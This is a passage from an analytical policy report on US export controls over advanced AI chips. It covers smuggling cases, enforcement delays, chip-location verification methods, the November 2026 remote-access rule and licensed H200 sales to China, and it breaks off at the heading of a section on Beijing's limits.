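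Singapore's authorities also ran into difficulties while investigating whether Megaspeed had made false declarations about server purchases. They held the chief executive's passport for eight months and asked Washington to help trace shipments, but two people familiar with the case told reporters that the authorities got little cooperation. They did not find enough evidence to charge the chief executive, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Singapore's prime minister said that the chips had gone to other countries and never entered Singapore, so investigators there would have had no chips to inspect.

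### What delay does to deterrence

| Case | Starting point | First public action | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper (Hsu) | First exports, October 2024 | Arrest after 7 months | Guilty plea after 12 months |
| Supermicro | Alleged start, October 2023 | Charges after 29 months | Sun's plea after 36 months; his sentencing due after 47 |
| Megaspeed | Commerce inquiry, 2024 | Blacklisting in November 2026 | No charges announced |

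Long delays weaken deterrence because a smuggler goes on earning in the meantime. Suppose that a smuggling business earns a a month, that the authorities close it after T months, and that a court then imposes a penalty F with probability p. The average profit is

aT − pF

Suppose smuggling earns 10 a month (a), the chance of punishment is 0.5 (p) and the penalty is 100 (F). The expected penalty is 50, so smuggling is profitable if it lasts more than five months. Stopping it after seven months, as in Hsu's case, leaves an average profit of 20. Stopping it after 29 months, as in the Supermicro case, leaves 240. To remove that profit, the court would have to raise the penalty from 100 to 580. If punishment were certain but the penalty stayed at 100, the smuggler would still make 190. Cutting the delay to five months would remove the profit without changing the penalty.

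The example assumes that smugglers keep their earnings and that the penalty does not grow with the amount smuggled. Fines can grow, since a court could fine Hao Global up to twice its gross gain, but a company with virtually no assets can't pay. Prison terms are capped at 20 years for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the main export-control statute, and Hsu faced at most ten years for his offences. Legislators could raise these limits, but that would not affect Chang unless he were arrested.

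Smugglers seem to react to charges, before anyone is sentenced. Reuters sources linked the spring 2026 shortage to the Supermicro charges, and it began more than a year before the first sentence is due. Earlier charges might therefore have brought an earlier shortage. The front company allegedly bought an average of about $100 million worth of servers a month over two years. If most of them went on to China, each month of delay in bringing charges let through roughly $100 million worth.

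More money would help BIS act faster, up to a point. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million to fund all the bureau's work in the 2027 fiscal year, less than the value of the servers that allegedly reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, doubt that even this would close the gap between the bureau's resources and its duties, and also blame outdated technology. But a shortage of money does not easily explain the Megaspeed delay, since by Bessent's account four agencies had already made up their minds.

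### Ways to check on exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald look for checks that the government could introduce within about a year without hiring many more officials. Exporters or independent auditors would do much of the checking. The paper rates how hard each method is to evade, based on the authors' judgement rather than tests. "High" means hard to evade even for a well-funded, state-backed group, "medium" means that a sophisticated smuggler could get round the method, and "low" means that a moderately resourced smuggler could do so alone.

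| Method | What happens | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | An auditor follows a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit the data centre and compare chips with records | High | Dummy servers, false labels |
| Fixed-camera video | An auditor watches through cameras installed in the data centre | Medium | Synthetic video |
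| Directed video tour | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them | Medium | Staging, synthetic video |
| Random return request | The owner must send in particular chips within a day or two | High | Replicas, swapped serial numbers |
| Response delay | A trusted server times the chip's replies | High | Manipulated networks or servers |
| Ownership and customer checks | The seller investigates the buyer's owners, directors and affiliates | Medium | Hidden owners, incomplete databases |
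| Audit of customer checks | An outsider reviews whether the seller did them properly | Medium | Customers whom the seller never reported |
| Line-of-business check | An auditor compares the buyer's stated use with its actual business | Low | A plausible front company |
| Computing-power audit | A cloud provider reports how much each customer used | Medium | Customers who split work among providers |

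The high rating for on-site inspections looks generous after the Supermicro case. Avellar and Grunewald discuss the case and note that one defendant allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They want inspectors to check people's credentials against a list supplied beforehand, look for tampered stickers and confirm that the equipment runs. A stronger test is to switch on a server and verify a chip's identity using the secret cryptographic key that each advanced chip contains, which a dummy would fail. The rating seems fair only if inspections include this test rather than rely on reading labels.

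Inspectors also need to know which chips should be there. BIS has records of shipments, but most owners don't have to keep an up-to-date inventory for it. A faked inspection can still help prosecutors. The hair-dryer footage and the false statements to the Commerce officer became part of the case against Sun.

Random return requests avoid the need to search a whole building. BIS would keep a register of chips, choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A small sample is enough to expose a large diversion. If a fraction f of an owner's chips has gone and BIS requests n of them, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is about

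1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If half the chips are missing, five requests to see randomly chosen chips have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If a tenth are missing, the chance is 65 per cent with ten requests and 96 per cent with 30.

Such requests should cause little disruption at an honest data centre. In a fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips each year because of faults, or about nine in every 2,000. A smuggler could in principle fetch a requested chip within the two-day deadline, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes only about four hours. But he would first have to get the chip back from the customer who had bought it, and then take it through customs twice.

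Customer checks can stop a sale before anything leaves the country. Exporters already have to investigate "red flags", such as an order too large for the buyer's business, and may not deliberately avoid learning the explanation. Engadget identifies the alleged front company in the Supermicro case as OBON, of Bangkok. American officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers needed, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plans in a friendly country were an opportunity, not a red flag, and that owning servers helps such firms raise money for buildings. This may explain why a start-up would order servers before it had room for them, but it does not explain why nobody established where $2.5 billion worth of them had gone.

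### Working out distance from delay

A location check based on response delay relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark records the round-trip time.

Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of T milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 200T km, half of it on the way out and half on the way back. The distance d to the chip therefore satisfies

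d ≤ 100T km

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre. A chip in neighbouring Malaysia could answer in a few milliseconds, which would prove that it was not in China.

A slow reply proves much less. If a reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, including in a Malaysian data centre with a congested connection. An owner can always make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies or sending them by a longer route. The inspector should therefore treat a slow reply as a failure to prove the chip's location and follow up with a visit.

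Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers might also shorten the delay with private fibre lines. This could fool an inspector who estimated distance from ordinary internet speeds, because normal traffic takes detours and is delayed at switches. Private fibre could not beat the limit above, but a radio link could, because radio waves in air travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. To allow for that, a cautious inspector would use d ≤ 150T. A 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which still rules out Shenzhen.

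The method is harder to use near a border. If China is only 100 km from the landmark, the reply has to arrive within a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign the message. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest dense networks of landmarks around high-risk countries. A smuggler could also cheat the check by taking over a landmark and recording false times, or by extracting a chip's key and using it to answer from a computer near the landmark.

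The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it would not have tracked the Supermicro servers on their way to China. But investigators could have used it to discover that thousands of servers had never come online in South-East Asia, perhaps within weeks of delivery if there had been a deadline for the first reply. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

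### Whether imperfect checks compound

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that smugglers can evade any single check, but argue that their costs compound when authorities use several together. That depends on whether the same trick defeats more than one check.

Suppose a document check, an ownership check and a video tour each catch half of all smuggling groups. If their failures are independent, a group escapes all three with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so together they catch 87.5 per cent.

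Now suppose that half of the groups have a corrupt manager in the buyer's company, who forges the papers, conceals the real owners and leads the video tour. The checks always fail against these groups and always succeed against the others. Each check still catches half of the groups, but they all catch the same half, so together they catch 50 per cent, no more than one check would alone.

In a middle case, 30 per cent of groups have a corrupt manager. To catch half of all groups, each check must catch about 71 per cent of the other groups. If the checks fail independently of each other, three checks catch about 98 per cent of those other groups, or 68 per cent of all groups. The table also shows the effect of adding a location check that catches half of all groups, whether or not they have a corrupt manager.

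| Groups with a corrupt manager | One check | Three checks | Three checks and a location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 87.5% | 94% |
| 30% | 50% | 68% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

If a share c of groups has a corrupt manager, checks that such a manager can defeat will catch at most a share 1 − c of the groups, however many checks are used. A corrupt manager can also lower the cost of smuggling. Three checks add 30 to that cost if each takes a different trick costing 10, but only 15 if one manager will defeat all three for a bribe of 15.

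The claim therefore holds best for checks that rely on different people and different evidence. The Supermicro allegations are closer to the lower rows of the table, since a small group allegedly deceived both the company's compliance staff and a government inspector. Forged documents could not have made a server in China answer a landmark in Thailand within a few milliseconds. But Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers run the landmarks, and chip makers profit from the sales that the landmarks might expose, so an outside auditor would have to test the landmarks as well.

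### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

Congress may soon make some form of location check compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that shows whether exported advanced chips have been illegally diverted. The department could choose inspections, sworn statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill was not yet law, and the White House could still ask for changes.

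The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the opposite. They responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. The association is right that nobody has tested the system on a large scale, but its doubts about feasibility are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's work on the same technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, concluded in September that signals from the chips would be the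 cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

Other critics find the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which could give owners time to prepare. She also thinks a year is too long. Commerce could partly address both problems, because the text does not appear to rule out unannounced visits and the year is only a maximum.

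In December 2025 Nvidia presented its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, voluntary software that customers can use to monitor their chips. The company confirmed that it could show which country the chips were in. In October 2026 Nvidia still played down the need for tracking, telling *MIT Technology Review* that the diversion found so far was insignificant beside the computing power China already had. American officials disagree. According to Bloomberg's sources, they believe that smugglers have brought more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors into China. At the end of November, just before its chief executive testified in Congress, Nvidia said that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery and to hire three more compliance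 and security officers.

Neither the bill nor a location check would stop a smuggled chip from working. An owner in China could disconnect it from the landmarks and keep using it, but the company that bought it from Nvidia or a server maker would have to explain where it was. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

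## Renting restricted chips in third countries

A Chinese company can use a Blackwell chip without owning one by renting time on it in a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre. The company sends its data there over a network and gets the results back. This remote access is a case of displacement, because the American ban on shipments made the best chips scarce inside China and led Chinese companies to use chips in other countries.

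South-East Asia built data centres to meet the demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review (2026). The main hub is Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Johor has fairly cheap electricity and good connections to submarine cables. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that 16 of Malaysia's 27 new data centres are there. Alibaba's cloud business has three data centres in Johor and three around Kuala Lumpur. ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, also uses capacity in Johor.

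### Why renting looked lawful

American export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technology move from one place or person to another. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that the controls did not cover selling computing capacity over a network. BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not explain whether a chip was "for" a company that only rented it.

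Politicians also read the law this way. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access. He told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports did not cover it. BIS supported the bill. The House passed it, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, but it has not become law.

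Lawful renting probably reduced demand for smuggled chips somewhat, because a company that can rent a B300 legally gains less from buying a smuggled one. Restricting rentals may bring some of that demand back.

### How much China rents

Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of Johor's data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. The figure covers all data-centre capacity, so it does not show how many restricted chips these companies use.

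King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses computing power as the number of H100 chips that would supply it. For the upper figure, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted chips belonging to companies that do not rent them out, sales to China, and capacity set aside for leading American developers. The remaining 9 million or so includes everything on the rental market, whoever uses it. The lower figure comes from press reports of Chinese companies' rentals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million.

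The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of that year, three-quarters of it from South-East Asia, and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. At 24 per cent, renting adds about 32 per cent to the capacity China has at home (24/76). Renting would add over 60 per cent by King's lower figure and at least 80 per cent by ChinaTalk's, so the estimates differ by a factor of two or more. This may be because of their dates or how they count chips made in China. Only the cloud companies have the records that could show which estimate is right, and King knows of none that shares them with the public or the American government.

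### How renting differs from owning

A data-centre operator can see how many chips a customer uses, when it uses them and who pays the bill. It can also cut the customer off within minutes, whereas nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled server in Shenzhen. When the lease ends, the customer keeps none of the chips.

These advantages have limits. The operator may not know who owns the customer, or may prefer not to ask. A customer that has finished training a model can also copy the weights to China and keep the model even if its access is later cut off. The threat of losing access is therefore more effective against a company that needs rented chips every day to run its models for users than against one that needs them for a single training run.

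An operator also has more to lose than a smuggler, so its R in the decision rule is large. It has invested in buildings and power, and it will want to buy the next generation of chips.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule on remote access, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It came into force on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The law firm WilmerHale,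 in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

The central provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, if they know that the data centre provides or will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide applications case by case. The provision also covers indirect access. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the example of a customer from elsewhere that trains or supplies models for a Chinese user.

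The licence requirement still applies after delivery. Suppose a Thai data centre buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. Sellers must warn their customers about this when they ship chips without a licence.

BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. The formula is

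TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions a second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 manages about 495 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 750 to 760 chips. The National Law Review article converted the limit for other hardware.

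| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Before selling to a foreign data centre, exporters must now obtain information about its know-your-customer checks, including whether it looks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs and restructurings. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale.

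A separate provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there, whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Sales under this exemption require monthly reports to BIS. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result as a two-tier market that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This advantage applies to importing chips, but WilmerHale found no exception for American operators in the worldwide limit, so an American cloud company in Johor can import chips without a licence but still needs one to serve Chinese customers above 12 million TPP.

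Existing operators have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to keep supplying "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule doesn't define "significant", but lawyers assume it includes anything above 12 million TPP. Operators who carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions", so one that needs Nvidia's next chips may give up a Chinese customer to stay eligible for them.

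The rule exempts computing power that a customer uses only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and posts in online shops and social media. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Checking whether a customer's use qualifies could be difficult, because the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model at different times. An operator would need to know what its customer is computing as well as how much.

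The November rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and no administration enforced. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of some model weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented it as a way to keep critical technology from moving offshore and have the world's AI run on American technology. BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, citing the burden on industry, resentment among second-tier countries and harm to American innovation, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS did not replace it with a comparable rule in the next 18 months.

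The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new limit is less than half that, but it applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use at a data centre, whereas the old allowance applied to chips delivered to a buyer.

### What a customer below the limit can do

Chinese companies can still rent 757 H100s at a foreign data centre without crossing the new limit. A model that needs 3 million H100-hours of training would take about 165 days on those chips. One that needed ten times as much computing power would take four and a half years, too long to be useful. The limit therefore allows mid-sized models and experiments but not the largest training runs. It restricts running finished models less, partly because TPP ignores memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, which helps it serve large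 models.

The limit also allows 27 servers with eight B300s each. Buying one of these servers on the Chinese black market costs about as much as renting it for six years at American rates.

The 12 million TPP limit applies to each data centre, not each customer. If two Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, the operator needs a licence to buy more chips for them, although neither company exceeds the limit alone. Spreading the chips over several sites does not avoid this, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres that share work as a single system, even if their only links are digital.

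Under a second test, BIS says that an exporter already needed a licence under the 2023 rule if one Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of its computing power. The two tests cover different arrangements, as these examples with a single Chinese customer show.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to the Chinese customer | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50 per cent? |
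|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 700 | No | Yes |
| 1,400 | 600 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 800 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

The gap is in the second row, because a Chinese company could rent 600 chips from each of ten unrelated operators, 6,000 in total, without any operator failing either test. It would struggle to train a single model on them, because the sites would have to exchange results constantly. They would then probably count as linked, and the operators would notice the heavy traffic. But the company could run finished models without connecting the sites.

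If a company split its rentals among several data centres, no single operator would see the total, but a chip maker might. Nvidia supplies many data centres, and if it collected full customer lists with each customer's ultimate parent, it could find one company on ten lists and add up the chips. The rule requires evidence of the data centre's checks, which may not include a full customer list. Shell companies would also make it harder to match customers to their parents. Avellar and Grunewald's computing-power audit has the same weakness unless one body collects the cloud providers' reports and knows who owns the customers.

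The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* cites analysts who call this a loophole but doubt that American cloud companies will risk serving Chinese competitors.

### Did earlier rules already ban it?

BIS maintains that some of this renting had been illegal since 2023. It considers chips exported for a data centre whose main user is a Chinese company to be "for" that company. It tells companies to report themselves if they broke the requirement.

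Lawyers were sceptical. The National Law Review article mocked the idea of a ban that nobody had noticed, and Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about earlier data centres "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) said that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. WilmerHale went further, questioning whether the law gives BIS authority over all parts of the new rule. It noted that BIS had backed the bill on remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed the extra power.

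BIS has a reasonable case in the narrowest situations, such as when an operator buys 5,000 chips because one Chinese company has agreed to rent them all. It is natural to say those chips are for that company. But BIS had twice told the industry that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, and it let the trade grow for three years without publicly applying the 50 per cent test. A company that relied on this has a good argument for at least leniency.

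The dispute may also lead some operators to keep quiet about past rentals, since reporting them would mean admitting to violations that a court might not recognise. Their reports would give BIS a record of these rentals, which it lacks. Other operators may over-comply by dropping every Chinese customer, including those well below the limit. BIS also has a weaker case for regulating past rentals than for the new limit, for which it has at least published a number.

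### Reactions in Asia and the cloud industry

Two Singaporean ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and discussing "trusted access" for Singaporean firms with the American authorities. They neither accepted nor rejected the rule, but said Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls.

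Malaysia had begun to respond before the rule came out. On 12 November the government said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report relayed by 박 (2026) in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Its trade minister also said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Malaysia has an incentive to supervise data centres well, because BIS will consider the quality of a country's export controls when it decides on licences. Washington has also threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

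Malaysia probably has the most to lose. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing at existing and planned data centres in South-East Asia. Lim Siew Khee, an analyst at the brokerage CGS International, expects investment to slow into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, while investors wait to learn how BIS will handle licences. Demand from domestic customers should keep some construction going.

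Chinese AI companies tried to reserve computing capacity abroad ahead of the rule, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing they would backfire on the United States. At the end of November it said it would implement the rule worldwide and work with the industry on compliance. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised to protect China's interests.

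### What would show whether the rule works

The rule was only about two weeks old in early December, and existing operators had until February to obtain licences. South-East Asian operators' resale of B300s shows that some of them expected to lose Chinese customers. But Chinese companies did not necessarily have less computing power, since they could have moved to other data centres.

The monthly reports will soon give BIS better information. They must include the buyer and its ultimate parent, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). They will show whether American companies are replacing local ones in the five countries. But they cover only sales to American-owned recipients, so BIS will have to get the figures for everyone else from licence applications. It would help if BIS published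 how many operators had applied by 17 February, how many it had refused and how much computing power the licences allowed.

The Institute for Progress made its forecast of 31 per cent before the rule came out, so it can serve as a rough estimate of what the rented share would be at the end of 2027 without the rule. If the actual share is close to 31 per cent, the rule probably did little. A lower share would not prove that the rule worked, because the share would also fall if China acquired more chips at home, whether from its own factories, licensed imports or smugglers. Researchers would also need the number of rented chips.

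They would also need figures from outside South-East Asia. An earlier press report said the licence requirement would cover Norway and South Africa too, but the published list left them out. If Chinese rentals fell in Johor and rose by the same amount in Norway, the rule would only have moved them. Comparisons with the weeks just before the rule could also mislead, because Chinese companies were rushing to reserve capacity then and a later fall might only be a return to normal.

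## Licensed chip sales to China

The United States has at times allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 and H200 chips to Chinese companies, giving them an alternative to smuggling or renting advanced American chips. But in 2026 each sale also needed Beijing's approval, and few chips got through.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the export limits that the US tightened in October 2023. The H100 can be 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. But the H20 had plenty of fast memory, which matters for running trained models, and it outperformed most of the chips that Chinese factories could produce in volume. By Epoch AI's count, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025 stopped the trade.

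In July 2025 the administration said it would let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials argued that Chinese companies might already be able to get chips at least as good as the H20, according to Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*. Some of their colleagues privately objected. Beijing then restricted imports of the H20, so sales did not recover.

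President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. It replaced a presumption of denial, under which applicants could expect a refusal, with case-by-case review. BIS predicted about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. The old presumption had evidently discouraged some of them from applying.

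### What a licence requires

The rule covers chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X barely does. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which appears to exclude any new chip Nvidia designs for China.

An exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

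- the sale will not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of shipments to customers for use in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export.

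The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Under the volume cap, China can receive at most one chip for every two that go to American customers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites researchers who estimated that the policy would allow Chinese buyers just under 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips the researchers expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

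Most of these conditions are easier to check before a chip is exported than afterwards. A laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but not who will be using it six months later. Tang and Tran warn that buyers can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide the real user. Licence applications for Chinese companies' data centres outside China still face a presumption of denial under the rule. Alibaba can therefore get a licence for H200s in Hangzhou more easily than for H200s in Malaysia, although American inspectors would have a much better chance of visiting the Malaysian site.

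### The government's share

Press reports give two rates for the government's share of the proceeds, one for the H20 chip and one for the H200. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to hand over 15 per cent of revenue from AI chip sales in China. That rate comes from the H20 arrangement of August 2025. Trump announced a 25 per cent fee for the H200.

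The January rule contains no fee or revenue share. The administration collects the money through an import tariff, which it imposed in parallel on chips covered by the same performance thresholds, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. The chips are made in Taiwan and incur the 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States for testing. Nvidia cannot easily avoid the tariff by shipping straight from Taiwan, because BIS still applies a presumption of denial to exports from abroad, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The administration may have chosen an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

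A 25 per cent tariff differs from a 25 per cent share of revenue. If Nvidia declares a chip at $20,000 and adds the $5,000 tariff to the price, the buyer pays $25,000 and the government receives a fifth of that. The tariff is also due when the chip enters the United States, whether or not Beijing later admits it to China.

### Approvals and deliveries

In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to start shipping H200s by mid-February, beginning with 40,000 to 80,000 from existing stock, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy the chips, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved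 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

The committee published the licence records on 19 November 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million chips, and by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 per cent, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Nvidia also named two firms in its applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, calls fronts for smuggling. *New York Times* reporters found empty offices at both addresses. It is unclear whether BIS approved sales through them.

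| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Washington approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Beijing might approve in total, as reported in July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Delivered to several large internet companies | about 10,000 each |

The last three rows come from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, carried in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. At the official Chinese list price in early 2026, about $27,000 a chip, that would buy roughly 90,000 H200s. The 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong would cost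 about $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sales, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile. Several companies with about 10,000 chips each would be much more consistent with the reported revenue.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). Huang had resigned five days earlier, and Nvidia reinstated him later that month.

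### Beijing's limits

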